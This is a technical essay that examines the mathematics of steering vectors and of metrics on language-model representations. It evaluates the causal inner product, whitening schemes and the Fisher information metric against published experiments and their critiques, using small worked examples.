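In February 2026, Venkatesh and Kurapath argued in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a model's behaviour does not uniquely determine a steering vector, even when the weights are fixed. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the logits change as the internal vector moves in each direction. A nonzero vector v₀ is a silent direction if Jv₀ = 0. For small steps, adding any multiple of v₀ to a steering vector v leaves its effect on the logits unchanged, so infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent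 to v.

However, J depends on the text. Suppose the first small model rescaled every embedding to length one before computing the logits. Adding (2, 1) to the story's embedding, (2, 1), would give (4, 2), which points in the same direction, so the logits wouldn't change. Adding it to the second text's embedding, (0, 1), would give (2, 2), which rescales to (0.71, 0.71) and makes "queen" more likely than "king". The direction (2, 1) is therefore silent for the story but not for the second text, and no direction is silent for both.

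The ambiguity that matters comes from directions that are silent for all texts, meaning that moving along them never changes the outputs. At the last layer, without rescaling, there are no such directions if Marconato and colleagues' diversity condition holds, because the differences between unembeddings then span the space. An analyst who knows the unembeddings can then calculate the displacement exactly from the change in the outputs. Earlier layers can have silent directions. For example, in a model that uses LayerNorm throughout, adding the same number to every coordinate of the residual stream doesn't change the outputs, because every later layer subtracts the average first.

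Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge in an appendix that only the directions that have no effect for any text matter, but they don't measure how many there are. They instead count the directions in which the internal vectors of 200 prompts vary noticeably. They find 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B, and treat the rest as having no effect. But 200 vectors cannot vary around their average in more than 199 directions, so the count was bound to be low. Adding a direction in which the vectors hardly vary can also have a large effect.

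Even if each text were sensitive to only 57 of Llama's 4,096 directions, 72 texts with unrelated sensitive directions would leave no direction silent on all of them. Real texts probably share many of their sensitive directions, so the remaining ambiguity has to be measured, for example by computing J for many texts and looking for directions that every J sends to zero. The choice of coordinates doesn't affect which directions are exactly silent, but it does affect which are nearly silent, because that depends on the size of the effect relative to the length of the displacement.

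### What the steering experiments measured

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested their argument on the instruction-tuned versions of both models. They studied formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they averaged the differences between the middle-layer vectors of 50 pairs of contrasting prompts to get a steering vector v. They then added random unit vectors perpendicular to v and used automatic classifiers to score the text the models generated.

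The researchers compared the scores using Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. By convention, a value below 0.2 is negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. A larger test with 50 random vectors gave averages above 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. On one set of prompts, the values for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

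These results can occur without silent directions. If a trait score depends mainly on one readout, a random vector will barely affect it, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to almost any readout. The random vector can still change the output in other ways.

The researchers' measurements of the logits suggest that it does. When the random vector was as long as v, adding it changed the next-token logits 54% to 105% as much as steering with v did. Some of this change could be a shift common to all logits, which doesn't affect the probabilities, but the added vectors clearly had an effect.

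Venkatesh and Kurapath divide the change in the logits from adding a random orthogonal vector to v by the change from replacing v with a random vector, and take ratios below 1 as evidence of equivalence. But replacing v also removes its effect, so the ratio can be below 1 without equivalence. If v and the random vectors had equally large effects on the logits, at right angles to each other, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. The ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 for Llama. The lower Llama ratios are what we would expect if v had a larger effect than the random vectors.

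In another test, they compared v with the first principal component of the internal vectors. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but steering with either gave similar trait scores, with a Cohen's d of at most 0.25. The lowest cosine was for sentiment in Llama, where Cohen's d was 0.19. However, the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so they could equally well have steered in the opposite direction. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the two vectors do the same thing, and may mean that neither changed the sentiment much. The published tables compare the trait scores of steered models only with each other, not with those of an unsteered model.

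### What equal behaviour can prove

Two steering vectors can have the same effect on one trait but different effects on another. In the first small model, adding either (1, 0) or (1, 1) to the story's embedding raises the share of the feminine words from 88% to 95%, so a classifier for femininity would give both vectors the same score. But the share of the French words stays at 73% with (1, 0) and rises to 88% with (1, 1), so a test for language would distinguish them.

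If two vectors produced identical outputs for every input text and steering strength, no behavioural test could distinguish them. An experimenter could claim only that some member of a set of equivalent vectors produces the effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath are right that successful steering doesn't prove that a vector is the only one for its concept. Their experiments support this conclusion, though they don't show that the vectors are equivalent.

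A stricter definition of steering would narrow the choice. Marconato and colleagues define *linear steering* as changing the most likely reply to one question while leaving the replies to other questions unaffected. In the small models, the displacement that raises the log-ratio of queen to king by 1 and leaves that of roi to king unchanged is (1, 0) in the first model and (1, −1) in the second. These are the same displacement in different coordinates. Finding it requires no inner product, but the analyst has to decide which other concepts should stay fixed.

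Fully determining a displacement takes as many independent conditions as there are dimensions, which is two here and 4,096 in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers usually check only a few side effects, so the choice of texts or a preference for short vectors determines the rest. Without the condition on roi, the shortest displacement that raises the log-ratio of queen to king by 1 is the gender readout (1, 0) in both small models, and in the second it also makes French words more likely.

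## How is the causal inner product derived, and does the evidence support it?

The *causal inner product* is a well-known attempt to choose a metric for a language model in a principled way. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) start from the fact that training doesn't determine an inner product. They then stipulate that concepts which can vary independently, such as gender and language, have directions at right angles. With some further assumptions, this gives a formula that can be computed from a model's unembeddings. The formula gives the same angles in both small models, but so do other formulas, and unrelated words would produce some of the patterns that seem to support it.

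### One concept, two directions

Park and colleagues treat a concept as a hidden variable that depends on the text so far and influences the next word. They identify each concept by pairs of words that differ only in that respect, such as king and queen or man and woman for gender. Two concepts are *causally separable* if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and language are separable because king, queen, roi and reine all exist. Changing English to French and English to Russian are not, because a word can't change in both ways at once. One can judge separability from the words alone, without examining a model.

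Each concept has two directions, a readout and a displacement. The readout is the direction shared by the differences between the unembeddings of the words in each of the concept's word pairs. Its inner product with a text's embedding gives the log-ratio of the probabilities of the two words in a pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. The displacement is the direction from one text's embedding to another's when the second text makes, for example, feminine words more likely without changing any separable concept. "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," might be two such texts.

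Park and colleagues prefer a readout from word pairs to a trained probe. If the French texts in a sample were mostly about men, a probe for gender could learn to rely on signs of French. Word pairs avoid this because both words in a pair are in the same language.

They prove that a concept's displacement has a positive product with the concept's own readout and a zero product with the readout of any separable concept. In d dimensions, these conditions determine the displacement's direction if the readouts of d − 1 separable concepts, together with the concept's own, form a basis. In the small models, one other concept is enough, and the conditions give the gender displacements used earlier, (1, 0) and (1, −1).

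### Right angles as a requirement

Two texts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find, so calculating the displacement from the readout would be useful. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can do this equivariantly from the readout alone. Park and colleagues supply the missing information with a causal inner product, their term for any inner product u·(Mv) under which the readouts of any two causally separable concepts are at right angles.

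Under such an inner product, Mw is the displacement for the readout w because it meets the two conditions that determine the displacement. Its dot product with w is positive because M defines an inner product, and its dot product with the readout v of a separable concept is v·(Mw) = 0. In the second small model, the inner product ac − ad − bc + 2bd corresponds to a matrix M with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). This matrix turns the gender readout (1, 0) into (1, −1), the correct displacement for gender.

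The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition. Saying that w and v are orthogonal under M means that steering with Mw leaves v's concept unchanged. Orthogonality here is therefore a convention with a useful consequence, and the theorem doesn't show that the two concepts are separate in the model in any further sense.

A causal inner product may also not exist, because at most d directions can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, whatever the inner product. LLaMA-2-7B, the model in the paper's main experiments, has 4,096 dimensions. If words can vary in more than 4,096 mutually separable ways, and each has a readout, no inner product can meet the requirement exactly. But if there are too few concepts, many inner products meet it.

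### From the vocabulary to a formula

In principle, one could collect the readouts of thousands of concepts and solve for M. Park and colleagues consider this infeasible because there are so many concepts and each readout is difficult to estimate, so they make a statistical assumption instead. Suppose we draw a token uniformly at random from the vocabulary. Learning that it is French should tell us little about whether it refers to a woman. More precisely, they assume that the products of the token's unembedding with the displacements of two separable concepts are independent, though the proof needs only that these products are uncorrelated. They draw tokens from the vocabulary instead of from ordinary text because separable concepts may be correlated in text for other reasons.

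To derive the formula, take d mutually separable concepts whose readouts form a basis. Scale each readout to length one under M, and make the readouts the columns of a matrix W. The right angles and unit lengths mean that WᵀMW is the identity matrix, so M⁻¹ = WWᵀ. The displacements are the columns of MW. Let C be the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, with every token counting equally. The covariances between the concepts' scores are then the entries of WᵀMCMW, and the statistical assumption makes this matrix diagonal. If we call it D⁻¹ and solve for C, we have

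M⁻¹ = WWᵀ and C = WD⁻¹Wᵀ.

The derivation does not determine the diagonal matrix D. Park and colleagues write that they have no principle for choosing it, and they use the identity matrix in their experiments. With D = I, the two right-hand sides are equal, so M = C⁻¹. The causal inner product of two readouts v and w is then v·(C⁻¹w), and the displacement for w is C⁻¹w.

The diagonal entries of D⁻¹ are the variances of the concepts' scores across the vocabulary. Setting them all to one means measuring each concept in units of its own spread, like standardising height and weight before comparing them. This is reasonable, but it is a choice of units. In 4,096 dimensions, an inner product has 8,390,656 free numbers. Requiring 4,096 concepts to be at right angles leaves 4,096 of them free, one for each diagonal entry of D.

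The choice of D doesn't affect the angles between the d concepts in the basis, or the directions of their displacements, but it can affect any other angle. In the first small model, for example, where the two concepts are gender and language, the inner products 4ac + 4bd and 4ac + bd both satisfy the derivation. D is the identity for the first and has diagonal entries of 1 and 4 for the second. The arrow from king to reine is at a right angle to the arrow from roi to queen under the first inner product, but the cosine between them is 0.6 under the second.

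### The same answer in both models, but not the only one

The formula passes the invariance test. In the first small model with equal token weights, C is a quarter of the identity matrix, so the gender and language readouts are at right angles. In the second model, C has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25). With its inverse, the inner product of (a, b) and (c, d) is 4(ac − ad − bc + 2bd), and the two readouts are again at right angles. Any change of coordinates A turns the readouts v and w into A⁻ᵀv and A⁻ᵀw and C into A⁻ᵀCA⁻¹, so v·(C⁻¹w) does not change.

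This argument works for any fixed set of token weights. Suppose we give king, queen, roi and reine weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, as we might if our English texts were mostly about kings and our French texts mostly about queens. The formula then gives a different cosine between gender and language, but it is still the same in both models.

| Inner product | Cosine, first model | Cosine, second model |
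|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dot product | 0 | 0.71 |
| C⁻¹, weights 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| C⁻¹, weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Invariance rules out the dot product but allows both sets of weights. Gender and language are separable, so the inner product must also make them perpendicular, and only the equal weights do. With the unequal weights, C⁻¹ turns the first model's gender readout into the displacement (6.25, −3.75). Adding it raises the log-ratio of queen to king by 6.25 but lowers that of roi to king by 3.75, so steering towards feminine words also makes French words less likely.

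However, equal weights work here only because the four words form a balanced set. Suppose the vocabulary also had tokens for "King" and "Reine" with the same unembeddings as the lower-case words. With all six tokens weighted equally, the cosine between gender and language would be −0.33, although neither readout would have changed. The result therefore depends on how the developers divided text into tokens. Real vocabularies contain many such irregularities. In LLaMA-2's vocabulary, for example, the French word "bas" is also a fragment of "basalt" and "basin", while "princess" has no token of its own.

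One could use the same criterion to choose the weights of a real model, but this would require reliable readouts for thousands of separable concepts. Park and colleagues introduced the statistical assumption to avoid having to find those readouts.

### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the formula on 27 concepts in the last layer of LLaMA-2-7B. Twenty-two concepts, such as verb to past tense and country to capital, came from a standard set of word analogies. Four others were pairs of languages, and the last contrasted common words with rarer synonyms. Each concept had between 4 and 63 pairs of single-token words.

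They first checked whether the word pairs for a concept share a direction. They left out one pair at a time, averaged the differences for the remaining pairs, and measured how closely the omitted pair's difference aligned with that average. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the omitted differences aligned much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation of a thing to its part, such as bus and seats. This is good evidence that many concepts have a readout.

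The causal inner products between most pairs of concepts were close to zero, and the exceptions generally made sense. The ten verb concepts overlapped with one another, and so did the language pairs. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French–Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar rules for capitals.

To their surprise, the ordinary dot product gave similar results. They suggest that the initial weights or the training process may favour unembeddings that vary about equally in all directions, which would make C⁻¹ close to a multiple of the identity matrix. That would fit Jiang and colleagues' argument that gradient descent favours the dot product. The causal inner product still did better for word frequency, which overlapped with many separable concepts under the dot product.

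The two inner products differed much more in Gemma-2B, where the causal inner product again made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular but the dot product did not. Park and colleagues suggest that the origin of Gemma's unembeddings may be meaningful, because the model uses the same vectors to represent its input tokens. A meaningful origin can't be the whole explanation, because moving the origin doesn't change the difference between two unembeddings.

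The Gemma comparison shows that the choice of metric matters in practice, but whitening gives the causal inner product an advantage in this test. Using C⁻¹ is equivalent to whitening the unembeddings and then taking dot products. After whitening, the differences between random pairs of tokens are typically nearly perpendicular, as random directions are. Concept directions computed from 27 arbitrary lists of word pairs would mostly have looked perpendicular too, but the plots don't include this baseline. The overlaps among verbs and among languages are more informative than the many values near zero, because whitening alone wouldn't produce those overlaps.

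Park and colleagues also intervened on the model by adding the displacement C⁻¹w for gender to the embeddings of 15 unfinished sentences, such as "Long live the". The log-ratio of the probability of "queen" to that of "king" rose, while the log-ratio for "King" and "king" stayed about the same. But adding C⁻¹w at the last layer changes the log-ratio for any two tokens by the causal inner product of w with the difference between their unembeddings, regardless of the text. The experiment therefore repeats the earlier comparison for individual word pairs.

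The same is true of a check on the statistical assumption. Park and colleagues show that the scores for gender and for English–French are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. The covariance between the scores for two readouts v and w is

v·(C⁻¹CC⁻¹w) = v·(C⁻¹w),

which is their causal inner product. The check can't fail if the two readouts are perpendicular, so it doesn't provide independent evidence.

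The effect on the most likely next word depends on the text. A strong enough push changed that word from "king" to "queen" after "Long live the", and to "woman" after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a".

In another experiment, the French–Spanish readout separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the gender readout did not. This supports the claim that a readout made from word pairs can also work as a probe. It is not evidence for a metric, because taking the product of a readout and an embedding doesn't require one.

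### Concepts inside other concepts

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extend the theory to concepts such as "animal", which have no natural opposite. They subtract the average from the unembeddings, multiply the result by C^(−1/2), and multiply the embeddings by C^(1/2). After these changes, the model's outputs stay the same, the causal inner product becomes the ordinary dot product, and a concept's readout and displacement point in the same direction.

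In this space, moving along the animal direction should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. This is possible only if every animal word, such as "cat" or "dog", has the same dot product with the direction. Park and colleagues expect real models to satisfy this only approximately. The shared value also gives the direction a length, so the vectors for different features can be added and subtracted.

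They prove that, if such vectors exist, the animal vector is perpendicular to the difference between the bird and mammal vectors and to the difference between the mammal and animal vectors. For example, the vectors could be (1, 0) for animal, (1, 1) for mammal and (1, −1) for bird. The vectors for a category's members are the corners of a shape called a polytope, such as a triangle for three members. As before, the right angles follow from a requirement about which words a direction may affect.

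To test the theory on Gemma-2B, the researchers used WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They kept every category with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary, which left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words, using a variant of the Fisher discriminant, and held out the other 30% for testing. The theory predicts a score of 1 for words in the category and 0 for others. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0.

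This is strong evidence that readouts for word categories generalise to new words. Whitening can't explain it, because shuffling keeps the same whitened vectors and changes only which word each one represents.

They also added the direction for one contrast and measured its effect on that contrast and on a narrower one. The table gives average changes in log-ratios, with standard deviations across word pairs.

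| Direction added | Effect on that contrast | Narrower contrast | Effect on narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | Mammal to reptile | −0.1 ± 1.2 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | Crystal to food | 0.4 ± 1.5 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | Athlete to player | −0.2 ± 1.1 |

The average effects on the narrower contrasts are close to zero, as the theory predicts. The standard deviations show that individual word pairs often moved by 1 or more, so the animal direction favours some reptiles over some mammals. These changes are again the same after every text. The researchers report largely similar results for LLaMA-3-8B.

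### Would made-up concepts do as well?

In 2025, Golechha and colleagues objected that almost any set of words would produce these right angles and polytopes. They ran the published code on five categories of around 100 unrelated words each, and on categories of emotions such as joy and sadness. The plots looked much like those for animals. The animal categories also gave similar plots when the researchers replaced Gemma's unembeddings with random vectors.

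They also argue that the result is inevitable if a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. If there are equally many tokens and dimensions, the whitened vectors form a square matrix with perpendicular columns of equal length. The rows of such a matrix are perpendicular too, and each row is a token. (This ignores the subtraction of the average, which makes little difference when there are many tokens.)

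For example, suppose king, queen, roi and reine have the whitened vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). We invent a meaningless category that contains only king and reine, and let its vector be the average of theirs, (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5). The difference between king and this category is (0.5, 0, 0, −0.5), which is at a right angle to the category's vector. Any other invented hierarchy would also produce a right angle. Golechha and colleagues' example adds the vectors instead of averaging them, so it doesn't produce this right angle, but their conclusion holds with averages.

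Gemma-2B doesn't meet the condition because it has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors perpendicular. In the first small model, which has four tokens in two dimensions, the whitened vectors of king and reine point in opposite directions. For real models, Golechha and colleagues rely on the weaker argument that random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

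Park, the first author of both papers, agreed in a public reply that the original experiments had too few baselines, and pointed to a revised version that includes them. Park also disputed the critics' emotion example, because they had plotted words for joy without estimating a vector for joy. With vectors estimated for both sadness and joy, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and sadness minus joy was 0.68.

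These numbers don't contradict the theory. It predicts a right angle between a category and the difference between that category and one of its subcategories, but joy is not a subcategory of sadness. The theory also doesn't require joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, since a text about feelings can make words for both more likely. The critics' results for unrelated words and random vectors are a more serious problem.

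The revised paper measures the cosine between a parent category's vector p and the difference c − p, where c is a child category's vector. The theory predicts that this cosine is zero.

| Unembeddings | Parent | Words used to estimate the vectors | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | True parent | All | Close to 0 |
| Original | Random category | All | Far from 0 |
| Shuffled | True parent | All | Close to 0 |
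| Original | True parent | Separate 70% samples for parent and child | Close to 0 |
| Shuffled | True parent | Separate 70% samples for parent and child | About −0.2 |

Park uses the random parents to argue, correctly, that high dimensionality alone doesn't explain the right angles. Unrelated vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, but they don't give a cosine of zero on this test. If p and c are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between p and c − p is −0.71. The cosine is zero only if the projection of c onto p is p itself.

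The shuffled unembeddings show that the right angle can also come from overlap between the categories. When all the words are used, every word in the child category is also in the parent category, which produces a right angle even if the vectors are random, as with the invented category of king and reine. To reduce the overlap, the researchers drew separate samples of words for the parent and the child. The right angle then remained for the original unembeddings but not for the shuffled ones.

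In this last comparison, the cosine for the shuffled unembeddings is close to the result of a simple calculation. Suppose all the token vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and the parent category has twice as many words as the child. With separate 70% samples, about 30% of the words in the child's sample are missing from the parent's, and the cosine is about −0.24. The original unembeddings do better because animal words that weren't in the parent's sample also score highly on the parent's vector.

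That is a real effect of meaning, but the test on held-out words had already shown it. If each category's vector is the average of its words, the right angle holds exactly when the parent's vector gives the child's words the same average score as the parent's own sample. This condition depends on products of displacements and unembeddings, which function-preserving changes don't affect. The revised experiments therefore support the claim that a direction for "animal" generalises to new animal words. They add little support for the causal inner product, because the baselines change the words and parents but always use C⁻¹.

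The polytopes are weaker evidence, because any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and any four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. Park replied that the contribution is the definition of the vectors, and that the theory predicts words clustered at the corners. In practice, the words are somewhat dispersed.

Hierarchical structure could also come from a simpler process. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives it from how often words appear near one another. In word2vec vectors for parts of the WordNet hierarchy, the first principal components separate broad categories and later ones separate finer categories. The paper finds the same pattern in large language models and concludes that the pattern need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions. However, this explanation also depends on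 the metric, because principal components do.

The theory's scope is also narrow. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the method works only for the unembedding layer and for concepts with single-token names, so it can't place Babe Ruth among baseball players. Park and colleagues describe the geometry of earlier layers as an open question because their whitening method applies only to the final layer.

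### Tests across languages

Languages are a harder test than the original 27 concepts because related languages have much in common. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) computed readouts for all 28 pairs of eight Germanic and Romance languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Under the causal inner product, most readouts for pairs that shared no language were nearly perpendicular to each other.

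Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening can produce right angles in a space with many dimensions, so they concentrate on the exceptions, which tended to involve similar languages. Examining these exceptions is more informative than counting right angles, but it doesn't establish whether the similarity lies in how the model represents the languages or in the word lists, since related languages often spell words alike. The researchers also describe their translated word pairs, some of them from Google Translate, as only approximate counterfactuals.

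The four languages in a family reportedly form a shape like a tetrahedron, but four points usually do. The steering experiments changed log-ratios for many concepts but had limited effects on the text the models generated.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tested whether the causal inner product helps carry a concept direction from one language to another. The usual method finds the rotation that best aligns the vectors for the two languages. They whitened the vectors before the rotation, using the unembeddings of each language's tokens, and undid the whitening afterwards. As a control, they whitened with a matrix with the same variances along randomly chosen axes.

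The test covered 17 models on four language pairs, giving 68 combinations. Whitening with the real matrix beat plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons, and whitening with the randomised matrix did so in 51.0%. The difference between the two was not statistically significant (p = 0.95). The average improvement in cosine was about 0.001 in both cases.

The experiment gives no support to the idea that whitening creates a better common space for different languages. However, it is a poor test of the causal inner product, for several reasons:

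- Park and colleagues' theory doesn't predict that a rotation relates two languages after whitening.
- The whitening matrix was not C. Acharya and colleagues didn't subtract the average unembedding, and they added 0.1 times the identity matrix. Where the variances are much smaller than 0.1, this addition makes the result close to the ordinary dot product.
- Their main method of finding a concept direction averages differences between final-layer vectors, which gives a displacement. The formula for carrying it across multiplies it by the inverse square root of the whitening matrix, which is the rule for readouts. A displacement needs the square root itself. With the wrong rule, a function-preserving change could alter the outcome.

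Another result in the same paper fits Park and colleagues' derivation better. Acharya and colleagues found that displacements tend to lie in directions along which the unembeddings vary little, while differences between the unembeddings of paired words tend to lie in directions of high variance. Multiplying readouts by C⁻¹ would produce this contrast. For example, if the unembeddings have variances of 4 and 1 along two axes, the readout (2, 1) has 80% of its squared length along the first axis, while the corresponding displacement, C⁻¹(2, 1) = (0.5, 1), has 20%. But other matrices that shrink the high-variance directions would also produce this qualitative pattern.

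*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* uses the causal inner product to put embeddings and unembeddings in one space, and then studies how concepts include one another, intersect and combine there. Any angle computed in that space still depends on weighting all tokens equally and on the choice of D.

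## Is any other metric better founded?

The causal inner product depends on choices that a model's outputs don't determine. To see whether a rival does better, we can put each one through three tests:

- **Invariance:** lengths and angles must stay the same when a function-preserving change alters the vectors.
- **Independent reasons:** any choice that remains, such as which texts or tokens to count, needs a reason other than the result the researcher wanted.
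- **Prediction:** the metric should predict something that nobody used to build it.

### Whitening by the spread of the embeddings

Cain treats whitening as a way to choose a metric. Let Σ be the average of hhᵀ over a model's internal vectors h for a collection of texts. If those vectors average to zero, Σ is their covariance matrix. After whitening, the dot product of two vectors u and v equals u·(Σ⁻¹v) in the original coordinates, which statisticians call the Mahalanobis inner product.

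This metric is invariant, because Σ changes along with the vectors, but it depends on which texts the analyst chooses. For the four balanced texts used earlier to illustrate LEACE, Σ is the identity in the first small model, and the displacements for gender and language are at right angles. If three quarters of the feminine texts are French and three quarters of the masculine ones are English, the cosine between the same two displacements becomes −0.5, even though the model hasn't changed.

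There is some reason to choose the model's training texts, but the angle would then depend partly on how often the French texts among them are about women.

Whitening also doesn't depend on what the model does with a direction. In the version of the small model whose third coordinate records text length and affects no output, whitening would give length the same spread as gender. The best evidence for whitening on prediction is Sarawatula and Klindt's finding that it made single dictionary features more useful for probing. That result is about training autoencoders and doesn't show whether an angle between two concepts means anything.

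### Counting words by how often they occur

Whitening the unembeddings instead of the embeddings removes the need for a collection of texts, but the analyst still has to decide how much weight to give each token. *Zipfian Whitening* (Yokoi, Kurita et al., 2024) argues for weighting words by their frequency. A table of word vectors has one row per word, so an ordinary average counts "isotropy" as much as "the", which is over a million times more common in English. Fifty words drawn with equal probability from such a table include "scintillation", "rubato" and "skookum", and hardly resemble English text. Yokoi and colleagues therefore use word frequencies to compute both the average they subtract and the covariance matrix.

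The researchers tested this on a benchmark of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. BERT and RoBERTa compute a new vector for every occurrence of a word, so ordinary whitening already counts common words more often. For these models, they had to rescale the vectors to make each word count equally.

| Similarity score (out of 100) | No whitening | Words weighted equally | Words weighted by frequency |
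|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 46.2 | 52.2 | 66.9 |
| word2vec | 57.0 | 56.0 | 66.5 |
| BERT | 63.8 | 60.5 | 64.9 |
| RoBERTa | 60.8 | 61.3 | 65.6 |

The strongest earlier method in the comparison scored 58.7 with GloVe and 63.0 with word2vec. This is a success on the prediction test because the metric is computed without human ratings. Frequency-weighted whitening is also invariant when applied to unembeddings, as is any whitening with fixed weights.

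The reasons for the weights are less secure. Yokoi and colleagues derive them from a model in which a word's probability is proportional to its overall frequency times the exponential of a dot product. An ideally trained word2vec has this form. The softmax formula of a language model has no frequency factor, and Yokoi and colleagues put language models trained in the ordinary way in the equal-weights group. They also argue that, in practice, frequency weighting removes more of what common words share, so that rare and informative words stand out. That helps in comparing sentences but may not help in comparing concept directions. They report in a footnote that scores improved when they took the frequencies from the test sentences, so the best weights depend on the task.

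A metric that scores well on sentence similarity doesn't necessarily make separable concepts perpendicular either. In the four-word example, unequal weights can move the angle between gender and language well away from 90 degrees.

### A metric from the probabilities

The *Fisher information metric* measures a displacement by how much it changes the next-token probabilities. (It shares only a name with the Fisher discriminant.) For an embedding f, write ψ(f) for the logarithm of the total that softmax divides by, so that log p(y | x) = f·g(y) − ψ(f). Adding a displacement u changes the probabilities, and the KL divergence from the old ones to the new ones is

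ψ(f + u) − ψ(f) − u·ḡ,

where ḡ is the average unembedding, with each token weighted by its probability after text x. The slope of ψ in the direction u is exactly u·ḡ, so the first-order terms cancel. For a small u, what remains is

KL ≈ ½ u·(Fu), with F = Σ p(y | x) (g(y) − ḡ)(g(y) − ḡ)ᵀ.

F is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings under the model's next-token probabilities after this text. The metric defines the squared length of a displacement u as u·(Fu). Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, point out that this is the variance of the changes that u makes to the logits. A displacement that raised every logit equally would have length zero, as it should, because it would change no probability.

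In the first small model, the displacement (1, 0) adds 1 to the logits of the feminine words and 0 to the others. After the story about the French queen, with the embedding (2, 1), the feminine words have 88% of the probability, so the displacement's squared length is 0.88 × 0.12, or 0.105. In the second model, the corresponding displacement (1, −1) changes the same logits by the same amounts, so its squared length is also 0.105. The metric is invariant because it depends only on probabilities and changes in logits.

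The formula becomes less accurate as the step gets longer. For this step, it gives half of 0.105, or 0.052, while the exact KL divergence is 0.041. For a step a tenth as long, it gives 0.00052, and the exact value is 0.00051.

Chentsov's theorem gives an independent reason to choose the Fisher metric over others that one could compute from probabilities. As *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) summarises the theorem, the Fisher metric is the only metric on probability distributions, up to an overall scale, that is invariant under all transformations that preserve statistical information. For example, suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to print each "queen" in red or blue ink. One outcome becomes two, but the colour carries no information about the text, so a sensible measure of the difference between two predictions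 should stay the same.

If a small step changes a token's probability p by δ, the token contributes δ²/p to the squared length. The coin toss splits the token into two outcomes, each with probability p/2 and change δ/2. Each contributes (δ/2)²/(p/2), so together they still contribute δ²/p. If we summed the plain squares δ² instead, the toss would halve the token's contribution.

### A different metric after every text

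Chentsov's theorem selects one metric for probability distributions, but the metric it induces on embeddings varies from point to point, so no single inner product gives the correct length everywhere. At the zero vector, every logit is 0 and the four words are equally likely, so the displacement (1, 0) has a squared length of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, more than twice its value after the story.

At the zero vector, the Fisher metric is the causal inner product carried over to embeddings. All tokens are equally likely there, so F is C, the covariance matrix with equal weights. The causal inner product of two readouts w and w′ is w·(C⁻¹w′), and it pairs them with the displacements u = C⁻¹w and u′ = C⁻¹w′. Substituting w = Cu and w′ = Cu′ gives u·(Cu′), which is the Fisher inner product of u and u′ at zero.

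This provides a reason, which Park and colleagues lacked, for setting D to the identity. But the reason applies only to a text after which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, and real texts are nothing like that. In a model that rescales its final vectors to a fixed length, no text can have the embedding zero.

Angles, like lengths, can vary between texts. In the small model, gender and language are perpendicular after every text because all four combinations exist. If we remove "reine" from the vocabulary, the cosine between the gender and language displacements is −0.5 at the zero vector and −0.80 after the story.

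Averaging F over many texts would give a single metric. Entesari and colleagues average it over continuations sampled from the model, and Picozzi averages it over a set of reference prompts. For the two texts of the running example, (2, 1) and (0, 1), the average squared length of the gender displacement is 0.18. The average is invariant, but it again depends on which texts are chosen. It also differs from frequency weighting. If we pool the model's predictions for both texts and use the resulting token frequencies, the squared length is 0.21, because pooling adds the variation between the texts to the variation within each.

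Comparing whole predictions doesn't require a single inner product. The Fisher–Rao distance is the length of the shortest path between two probability distributions, where the Fisher metric measures each small step. For distributions p and q, it is twice the angle whose cosine is Σ√(p(y)q(y)). The two texts in the running example are 0.87 apart in both small models, although the cosine between their embeddings is 0.45 in one and −0.45 in the other.

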